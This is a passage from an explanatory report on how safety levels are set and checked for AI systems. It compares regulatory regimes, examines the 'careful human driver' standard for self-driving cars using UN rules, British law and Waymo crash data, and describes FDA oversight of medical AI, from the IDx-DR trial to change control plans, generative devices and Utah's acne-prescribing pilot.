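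The effect of NIST's framework is hard to estimate because firms don't have to report whether they use it. South Korea's Act is less than a year old and its fines haven't started.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who sets the level? | Who checks it? | What happens below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIST framework | The firm, unless a contract or another law does | The firm, or its customer | Nothing under the framework itself; possibly a breach of contract or the loss of a legal defence |
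| United States: bank model guidance | The bank | The bank's validators, with examiners reviewing their work | The bank adjusts or rebuilds the model; regulators act if the bank is unsafe or breaks the law |
| China: generative services | The state, through a national standard | The provider or a hired assessor, then the authorities | No permission to launch; later, orders to correct or suspend the service |
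| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Mostly the firm | The firm, with investigations by the ministry | An order to stop or correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
| Britain: existing regulators | Each sector's law and regulator | Depends on the sector | That sector's usual penalties, including orders to stop and large fines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (private certificate) | The firm | A certification body, which checks the management system and not the product | No direct effect; a firm whose management system fails can lose its certificate |

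## Must a self-driving car match a careful human driver?

Unlike most AI products, self-driving cars have an obvious comparison, because millions of people already drive and the police record many of their crashes. British law and new United Nations (UN) rules both use a careful human driver as the reference level, but neither gives that level a numerical value.

### How human driving became the reference level

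Early discussions mostly compared the total harm from automated and human driving. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving. Like the French "at least as good" principle, this criterion applies only to the overall result.

The careful driver standard comes from the law on fault. In Britain, a person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what would be expected of a "competent and careful driver". Courts apply this test to a specific act, such as pulling out of a side road without looking. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, uses the same phrase in its requirements for approving cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the UN's 2026 rules later adopted the standard too.

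An authority that approves a whole fleet needs a more exact description of the careful driver than a judge does. A judge can watch a video and decide whether somebody drove carefully, but the authority has to predict millions of trips that haven't happened yet.

### Two model drivers in a simulation

Regulation 157 describes how a careful human driver would perform in three motorway emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes hard, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slow or stationary vehicle. A computer runs the automated system and a mathematical model of a driver through the same situations. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. If even the model driver crashes, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

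One of the models describes a driver who reacts only to emergencies. When another car cuts in, she notices it once it has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. She takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Her braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, slowing her by about 7.6 metres per second every second.

Suppose she is driving at 100 km/h and a car doing 70 km/h cuts in. The gap between them closes at 8.3 metres per second, and it shrinks by:

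- 9.6 metres in the 1.15 seconds before she brakes
- 4.5 metres while her braking builds up
- 2.4 metres under full braking, until the speeds match

The crash is therefore preventable if the gap is more than about 16.5 metres when the careful driver notices the other car. At 12 metres she would hit it with a speed difference of about 28 km/h, so an automated car is allowed to hit it too. But a computer that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 8.6 metres, so a human reference level can allow a crash that the machine could easily have avoided.

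The models in the original regulation had another weakness: they either did nothing or braked fully. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) argues that careful people slow down gently before an emergency develops. Its alternative, the fuzzy safety model, grades the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion. In the example, a driver who had already slowed by 10 km/h would need a gap of only 10 metres. More crashes count as preventable under this model, so the automated system has to avoid more of them. The fuzzy model was also the best of four at classifying situations from real traffic, and the regulation now includes it beside the model that brakes only in emergencies.

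Neither model is a measurement of how careful people actually drive. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, one of the two generally braked later than the human drivers had. (The comparison flatters the humans, since a near-crash is by definition one that somebody avoided.)

### What the UN voted for in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The requirements come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements.

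| | Global Technical Regulation | Draft UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States | 1958 Agreement |
| Effect | Each country starts a process to put all or part of it into national law, or explains in writing why it can't | An authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval |
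| Status | Established in June 2026 | Awaiting possible objections |

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months. It would take effect on the day it is adopted, around the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that day, is not bound when it takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't fit this procedure.

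Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the main duties in the January draft of the global version:

- Safety management system. The manufacturer needs procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles are on the road, and an auditor examines them.
- Testing. The manufacturer combines simulation, test tracks and public roads, and has to show that each method is credible. For a simulator, this could mean comparing its braking distances with those of a real car.
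- Safety case. The manufacturer has to submit one showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- In-service monitoring. The manufacturer reports serious events after release, and periodically reports wider trends.
- Data storage. Each vehicle records what its driving system did, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This is sensible because a car may meet almost anything on the road, and fixed tests would tempt manufacturers to build cars just to pass them, as Volkswagen did. But how safe a car must be depends on the requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, not on audits and safety cases.

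### Manufacturers interpret the careful driver

The UN's draft guidance calls the careful driver a "general concept". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it has determined and applied the concept, taking account of national differences. The manufacturer may compare its system with a model driver, show that the system behaves as careful drivers do, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed better.

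Two manufacturers can therefore defend different levels. In the cut-in example, one might use the Regulation 157 driver, who starts braking after 1.15 seconds and needs 16.5 metres. Another might use an alert test driver who starts after 0.8 seconds and needs 13.6 metres. A crash that begins with a gap of 15 metres is preventable only for the second manufacturer.

The guidance isn't final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. If Regulation 185 takes effect in January, authorities may have to assess the first applications using a draft of the guidance.

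In comments to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car industry and a consumer group both criticised the comparison with a careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, complained that the comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria". The Alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers develop measures for particular driving situations. Unreasonable risk is no easier to measure, because someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. American regulators usually decide this when they investigate a possible defect in vehicles already on the road.

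Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the comparison as a starting point but wants objective criteria and an independent assessment of each safety case. Without these, it warns, the decision that a car is safe enough "rests solely with the manufacturer". The Alliance replies that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles before sale, and that no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for.

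The lack of capacity is a good reason to train assessors, but not to accept a manufacturer's own definition of careful driving without review. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority can at least reject a weak definition before the car goes on sale. If the United States adopts the safety case but keeps self-certification, nobody outside the company will have to read the safety case before the car goes on sale.

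### Why Britain proposes "equivalent"

Britain's Act allows ministers to require safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, or higher. The government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated Vehicles*, proposes "equivalent". It looks back at three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered:

- As safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning one for which she would be to blame.
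- Safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The government rejects the average driver as too low a standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It rejects a standard above the careful and competent driver mainly because nobody has defined one. When it asked for evidence in 2025, people described the better-than-careful driver as spotting hazards earlier and adapting to surprises, much as they described the careful driver. A higher British standard would also add to the UN requirements and, in the government's view, delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

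The draft lists ten principles of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and responding to emergency services. Officials can check these before a vehicle is authorised. Britain's driving-test agency has already helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach, but defines the careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which sounds stricter than most people would expect.

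The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials will be too small to prove such a figure for some time, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the 2013 rate for American human drivers. By the 3/p rule, showing directly that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a death.

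Behaviour is easier to test. But the government also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers, and this doesn't necessarily follow. A car can keep its distance and signal correctly throughout a test and still fail to recognise a child in a costume. Ministers will have to check the assumption in the annual safety report the Act requires them to publish.

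The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government said it would publish a summary of the responses along with its own.

### What the public workshops found

Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood it meant better than average. They described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and hardly mentioned casualty figures.

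They also applied the phrase very strictly, often assuming that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents described to them. The researchers recommend explaining that the standard means "the very best drivers", whereas the consultation describes it only as above average. A manufacturer could choose a level near the bottom of the wide range between the two.

Participants wanted the government to set the level and an independent body to check it. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers and put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety data. Six workshops can't show what the whole country thinks, but they suggest that a safety case reviewed only by its author would reassure few people.

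### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that a driverless car can beat human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The Waymo figures that the British government used in 2026 cover 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. A separate study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles.

| Measure | Miles driven by Waymo | Compared with human drivers |
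|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury | 56.7 million | 85% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 56.7 million | 92% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 56.7 million | 82% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a motorcyclist | 56.7 million | 82% fewer |
| Claims for damage to property | 25.3 million | 88% fewer (9, against 78 expected) |
| Claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% fewer (2, against 26 expected) |

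Waymo's researchers produced the peer-reviewed crash comparison, which compared the taxis with human drivers in the areas where the taxis operate. The insurance study took its human baseline from Swiss Re's records of private cars, but Waymo supplied the data on its own fleet. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether somebody called the police. The study also compared Waymo's taxis with recent human-driven cars, many of which have automatic emergency braking, and still found that the taxis had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

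These differences are too large to be luck. Two injury claims is a small number, but even if the true average for that distance were seven, it would be more than 70% below the human figure. We can't yet draw the same conclusion about deaths, because 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance that RAND's calculation requires.

The comparison is also with the average driver, not a careful one. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as the average. A car with 85% fewer crashes than average would have 70% fewer than a careful driver, but a car with 20% fewer crashes than average would have 60% more than a careful driver. A company with a much weaker record than Waymo's could therefore truthfully advertise that its cars crash less often than human drivers and still fall well short of the British level.

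In 2022 Waymo tested its software against something closer to a careful driver, a model of a person who is always alert and watching the road. It simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Arizona and replaced one of the drivers with the model. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo built both the model and the simulation, so this is weaker evidence than the insurance claims.

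None of this would be enough for approval in Britain. Under the tenth draft principle, comparisons with human drivers should use similar places, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The figures don't apply to other companies either. Consumer Reports wants American regulators to collect data on the miles each automated fleet drives as well as its crashes, because regulators can't tell from crash counts alone whether one fleet is safer than another.

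### Can a better average hide a worse risk?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that reducing total crashes isn't enough. One of their reasons is that automation can move risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would injure 30 people in cars and 50 pedestrians. Total serious injuries would fall by 20%, but serious injuries to pedestrians, who gain nothing from the new cars, would rise by two-thirds.

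Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, all of whom had far fewer injuries. But these are large groups, and a smaller group could still be worse off. To check this for wheelchair users, for example, the company would need separate figures, which would take years to collect because crashes involving wheelchairs are rare.

Koopman and Widen also point out that a good overall safety record has never excused a particular failure. A driver who has gone thirty years without a crash is still at fault if she runs a red light and hits somebody. A manufacturer has to recall cars with a dangerous defect even if they are safer overall than the cars they replaced. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver.

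Two American cases support them. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Hardly any human driver would have moved off without checking where she was. (The January draft of the UN's global rules requires a vehicle to stay still after a collision until somebody in authority directs it, a duty that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers impractical where help may be slow to arrive.)

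In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its software that December. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have appeared in a table of injuries, even though the law the cars broke exists to protect children crossing the road.

The British draft partly addresses this criticism. Its sixth principle is that developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft doesn't specify how much. A firmer rule would set a separate limit for each vulnerable group, based on its risk from human drivers today. It would also treat repeated violations of particular laws as failures even when nobody is hurt, because regulators can count violations much sooner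 than deaths.

### Is the human level too low?

The Scottish Law Commission records that some people thought all three proposed standards were too low. Many of those who responded to the government in 2025 also considered "careful and competent" unambitious for a machine that doesn't tire and can look in every direction at once. The cut-in example supports this view, since the Regulation 157 driver needs almost twice the gap that a fast computer would. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones.

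Manufacturers object that a level higher than a careful human driver's is undefined, can't be measured and would keep safer cars off the road. The first two objections apply almost as well to the careful-driver level, which the UN leaves manufacturers to define. A regulator could also define a stricter level quite easily by shortening the model driver's reaction time from 1.15 seconds to 0.5.

The objection about delay is better. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year. Suppose self-driving cars could take over a tenth of all driving, where human drivers would cause 160 of those deaths. Cars that are 40% safer would save 64 lives a year. A stricter level might produce cars that are 60% safer and save 96 lives a year, but they would arrive three years later. During the delay, 192 people would die whom the first cars would have saved. At 32 extra lives a year, the stricter level would need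 six years to make up for those deaths, and it might never make up for them if the first cars improved through software updates in the meantime.

The calculation depends on invented figures for safety and delay, and it assumes people will use the cars as soon as they are available, which isn't certain. The British consultation cites a survey by DG Cities, a research group, which found that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could greatly increase public support. A loose safety level that led to a few shocking crashes might delay the technology longer than a strict one.

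A regulator can avoid part of the dilemma by raising the level over time. It could admit cars that match a careful driver, as Britain proposes, and then require new models to match the safest fleets already on the road. Participants in the British workshops expected the benchmark to change in this way. If Waymo's results hold up elsewhere, a car only as safe as a careful human driver will soon be among the more dangerous self-driving cars available.

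## How are medical AI systems kept safe and effective as they change?

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result. The system screens photographs of the eye, as the invented tool in earlier sections does. The FDA has to decide how well such a product must perform before authorising it, and how much the developer may change the software afterwards without another review.

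### How the FDA sets a level

American law requires a "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but doesn't define this numerically. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer instead shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate's performance then serves as the reference level, so nobody has to specify an acceptable error rate.

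Small losses can add up under this method. Suppose reviewers treated a difference of 2 percentage points as equivalent. A device that catches 87% of disease could be the predicate for one that catches 85%, and that one for a device that catches 83%. The fifth successor would catch only 77%, even though each device was judged equivalent to the one before it. Manufacturers also choose their own predicates, so a new device doesn't have to match a much better one already on the market.

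A new kind of device has no predicate. Its developer can apply through a route called De Novo and run a trial against performance goals, which are minimum scores set before the trial starts. If the FDA agrees to the application, it also writes special controls, which apply to every later device of the same type. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's record on the 2018 eye system, lists the special controls for software that diagnoses disease of the retina. Among other things, the developer must:

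- analyse the hazards and document the software
- test the device under the conditions expected in use, and report its accuracy with confidence intervals
- measure how much results vary between users and between cameras
- train users, and test whether the training works
- write a protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- warn users not to rely on the device for other diseases

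None of these controls sets a minimum sensitivity. They determine what evidence a competitor must produce, while the predicate supplies the level.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. Its performance goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%.

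In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx's diagnostic software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. At least one team member was affiliated with IDx. The staff who took the pictures for the software had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took more detailed images of the same eyes. Three expert readers used these to decide by majority vote who had diabetic eye disease, without seeing the software's answers.

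| | Goal | Correct results | Corrected score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 diseased patients | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 other patients | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The correction is needed because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar, in order to find enough disease.

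IDx-DR clearly met its goal for specificity. The result for sensitivity is less certain, because the interval extends below 85%. A system that catches 85% of cases in the long run would catch 173 or more out of 198 about one time in five. IDx-DR would have had to catch about 177 to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity was above 85%.

Abràmoff and colleagues counted the goal as met because the measured sensitivity was above 85%. They also calculated a worst case, in which they counted all 40 patients without a complete expert diagnosis against the software. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. They concluded that even this result ruled out the inferior performance they had specified beforehand, so that level must have been below about 77%. The trial is strong evidence that IDx-DR catches more than three-quarters of cases, but only moderate evidence that it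 catches more than 85%.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR even though it missed about 13 diseased patients in 100, compared with the 1 in 100 that the invented eye tool may miss. This seems reasonable. The software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of its misses were less urgent. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the realistic alternative to IDx-DR was no examination.

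The authorisation also depends on conditions outside the software. IDx-DR couldn't grade the photographs of 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. These patients are safe only if the clinic follows the instruction to retest or refer them. The software works with only one model of camera. It gave negative results for 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, so the label warns against relying on it to detect other diseases.

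An almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory data set, 10 percentage points higher. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's inexperienced photographers and partly to the better images used for the expert diagnosis, which showed disease that wasn't visible in the software's photographs. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems, reports that a Dutch study's estimate of IDx-DR's sensitivity also varied, from 79% to 91%, depending on how the researchers graded the disease for the reference standard.

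Later versions needed much less evidence. The FDA cleared one in 2021 with no new clinical data, based on software checks and a usability study, according to the record Innolitics reproduces. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the next version, cleared in 2022, was tested on data from the original trial and had 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. Reusing the data avoids the work of a new trial and makes versions easy to compare. But it can't detect changes in patients or cameras since the trial, and a developer who tests many versions on the same 198 diseased patients may choose one that happens to perform well on them.

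### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future updates authorised together with the original device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly gave the FDA this power. (EU law also allows changes that the provider determined in advance.)

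The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version, describes in more detail. If the developer of the eye tool wanted to support a second make of camera, its plan might contain:

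1. Description of modifications. The developer will retrain the tool on photographs from the new camera. It won't add any new diseases.
2. Modification protocol. The developer specifies where the photographs will come from, how it will retrain and test the tool, and how it will deliver the update and inform clinics. The acceptance criterion is at most 12 misses among 1,950 diseased patients photographed with the new camera, and no more misses than before on a fixed set of photographs from the old one.
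3. Impact assessment. The developer weighs the benefit, that more clinics can use the tool, against the risk that retraining makes it worse for existing patients, and explains how the tests control that risk.

If the update meets the criteria, the developer can release it without another application. If the tool misses 13 patients, the update doesn't meet the terms the FDA authorised, and the old version stays in use. The developer can then improve the update and test it again, or apply for a separate review. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that changes outside an authorised plan still need a separate review. A good protocol would also limit the number of attempts and require new patients for each, because a poor update could otherwise eventually pass by luck.

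A developer can update a tool only as often as it can find enough new patients to test it on. The group of clinics in the earlier monitoring example sees about 100 diseased patients a month, so a test on 1,950 of them would take more than a year and a half. A developer making quarterly updates would have about 300 new diseased patients for each one, barely enough for the 299-patient test that allows no misses. Even a tool twice as good as required usually fails that test. A developer who wants frequent updates therefore has to recruit many more clinics, reuse old photographs or accept weaker evidence.

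Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Of those 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment.

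Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. The FDA first issued final guidance only in December 2024, which may partly explain the low use. A plan is also useful only if the manufacturer can foresee the change and define a test for it years ahead. The missing impact assessments are more worrying, because without one a hospital will struggle to judge whether a future update suits its patients.

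### What happens after release

Clinical evidence for most authorised devices is thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 |
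| Posted trial results | 12 |
| Evaluated outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 |

A search like this misses unregistered studies and studies that don't name the product clearly. Some devices also don't need an outcome trial. A test of image quality may be enough for software that sharpens scans, for example. But many others influence treatment decisions, and according to the table, hardly anybody has tested the effectiveness of these devices, although manufacturers may have tested their accuracy.

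A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before release could have found many of the faults. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Sixty of the 950 devices were recalled, but the other 890 don't necessarily work well. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, and a slow rise in missed disease may never lead to one. Across all medical devices, with or without AI, there were more than 1,100 recalls in 2025, including 145 in the most serious class, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026).

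On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Under the plan, hospitals across the country will join an advisory group and supply 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. It will publish the results on a website with dashboards for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. The FDA has now authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the first year can cover only some of them. Hospitals can join until March 2027, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a doctor.

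The system could detect declines in performance that individual hospitals miss, because one hospital rarely has enough cases to detect a decline and can't see other hospitals' results. It will work only if the data include correct answers to compare with the devices' outputs. Counts of alerts and complaints wouldn't have revealed the cases of sepsis that Epic's model missed. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better than average at maintaining their software, in which case their results would overstate how well the devices perform elsewhere.

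A dashboard also can't switch off a failing device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to decide before they buy a device how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. If the purchase contract includes a reference level, staff will know which dashboard result should trigger a decision about taking the device offline.

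### Generative systems and the two axes of risk

A generative system, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice, has no fixed list of possible answers. In August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It did so in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for ideas and doesn't change any rules.

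The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on two axes. One axis is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the function acts, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, for example a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
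3. It takes an action while a clinician supervises.
4. It acts entirely by itself.

A function would need more evidence as it moves up either axis. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An answer's wording alone doesn't determine where it ranks. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids the word "should".

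Lenz compares the axes to the usual combination of severity and probability, since errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the system. But independence is only a rough substitute for probability. If a busy doctor approves every suggestion without reading it, a function classed as supervised is in practice autonomous, and its position on the grid makes it look safer than it is.

The FDA is considering a way of testing these systems that is modelled on how doctors qualify. The developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, testing whether it can recognise emergencies, calculate doses and stay within its intended role, among other things. Missing an emergency and sending every patient to hospital would both count as failures. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which might involve running the system silently alongside normal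 care, using actors as patients, or conducting a full clinical study.

The FDA also asks what to compare the system with, and suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). These are different levels. If three doctors are each right in 80% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority verdict is right in about 90%. A system that is right in 85% of cases would pass against the median doctor but fail against the panel.

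### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Much of the disagreement concerns how strictly the grid should bind companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a device. It also wants a device's placement to guide risk management and evidence without automatically deciding which approval route applies. Otherwise, it argues, a small change in how a device is described could greatly change the manufacturer's obligations, and manufacturers would design their products around the boundaries.

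Both requests are reasonable, but granting the second would mean that a high position on the grid has no fixed consequence. A manufacturer and a reviewer could then agree that a product is dangerous and still disagree about how much evidence it needs. A sliding scale with published minimums would avoid the sudden jumps without leaving everything to negotiation.

The Chamber also objects to treating advice as riskier simply because a patient receives it. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment with one that recommends changing a dose immediately. That distinction is sound, but so is the FDA's concern, because patients usually can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong.

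Healthcare providers are more worried about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for faults in the model, which doctors cannot inspect, but less so for faults that arise from one hospital's records, patients or staffing, which the developer may never see unless the hospital reports them.

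The most consequential dispute is over the FDA's question of whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies build and submit such devices, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial examines one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. It also argues that the cost of trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

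The trade makes sense where failures are frequent, mild and quick to show up, as wrong recommendations for a rash cream usually are. Missed cancers are rare, serious and may take years to appear, so monitoring would find the problem only after many patients had been harmed. ECRI is also still recruiting hospitals for its system. Until the system works, the FDA would be giving up evidence it can demand now for evidence it may not get.

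There is little practical experience to settle the argument. MedTech Dive writes that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a system the FDA cleared in December 2025, but says that its language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol of conventional rules determines the treatment.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah comes closer to autonomous treatment. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

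| Patients | Physician's review | What a perfect record up to then would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued | Error rate below 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterwards | Error rate below 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column shows the result of applying the zero-failure rule, assuming that the physician notices every error. The design seems sensible for mild acne and a short list of creams, because mistakes in the first stage reach no patients and most mistakes in the second are reversible. The system would rank high for independence and low for harm on the FDA's grid.

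The patient counts are too small to find rare, serious errors. If the system prescribed a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy to 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of no such case among the first 500. Fixed rules, such as a compulsory question about pregnancy, protect against that hazard better than a physician's review does. Reaching a patient count is also a weak reason to relax oversight unless the error rate is acceptable. Five bad prescriptions among the first 100 should extend the first stage, and a new version of the model should probably restart the count.

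The same schedule would be reckless for insulin or blood thinners, where one error in 500 can kill. Physicians who review prescriptions can confirm only that the choice was reasonable. Finding out whether the service is effective requires asking patients a few months later whether their skin improved.

### When a system outscores doctors

AI systems now do far better than doctors on some test cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which Microsoft gave simulated cases to its system MAI-DxO and to generalist physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis.

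| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
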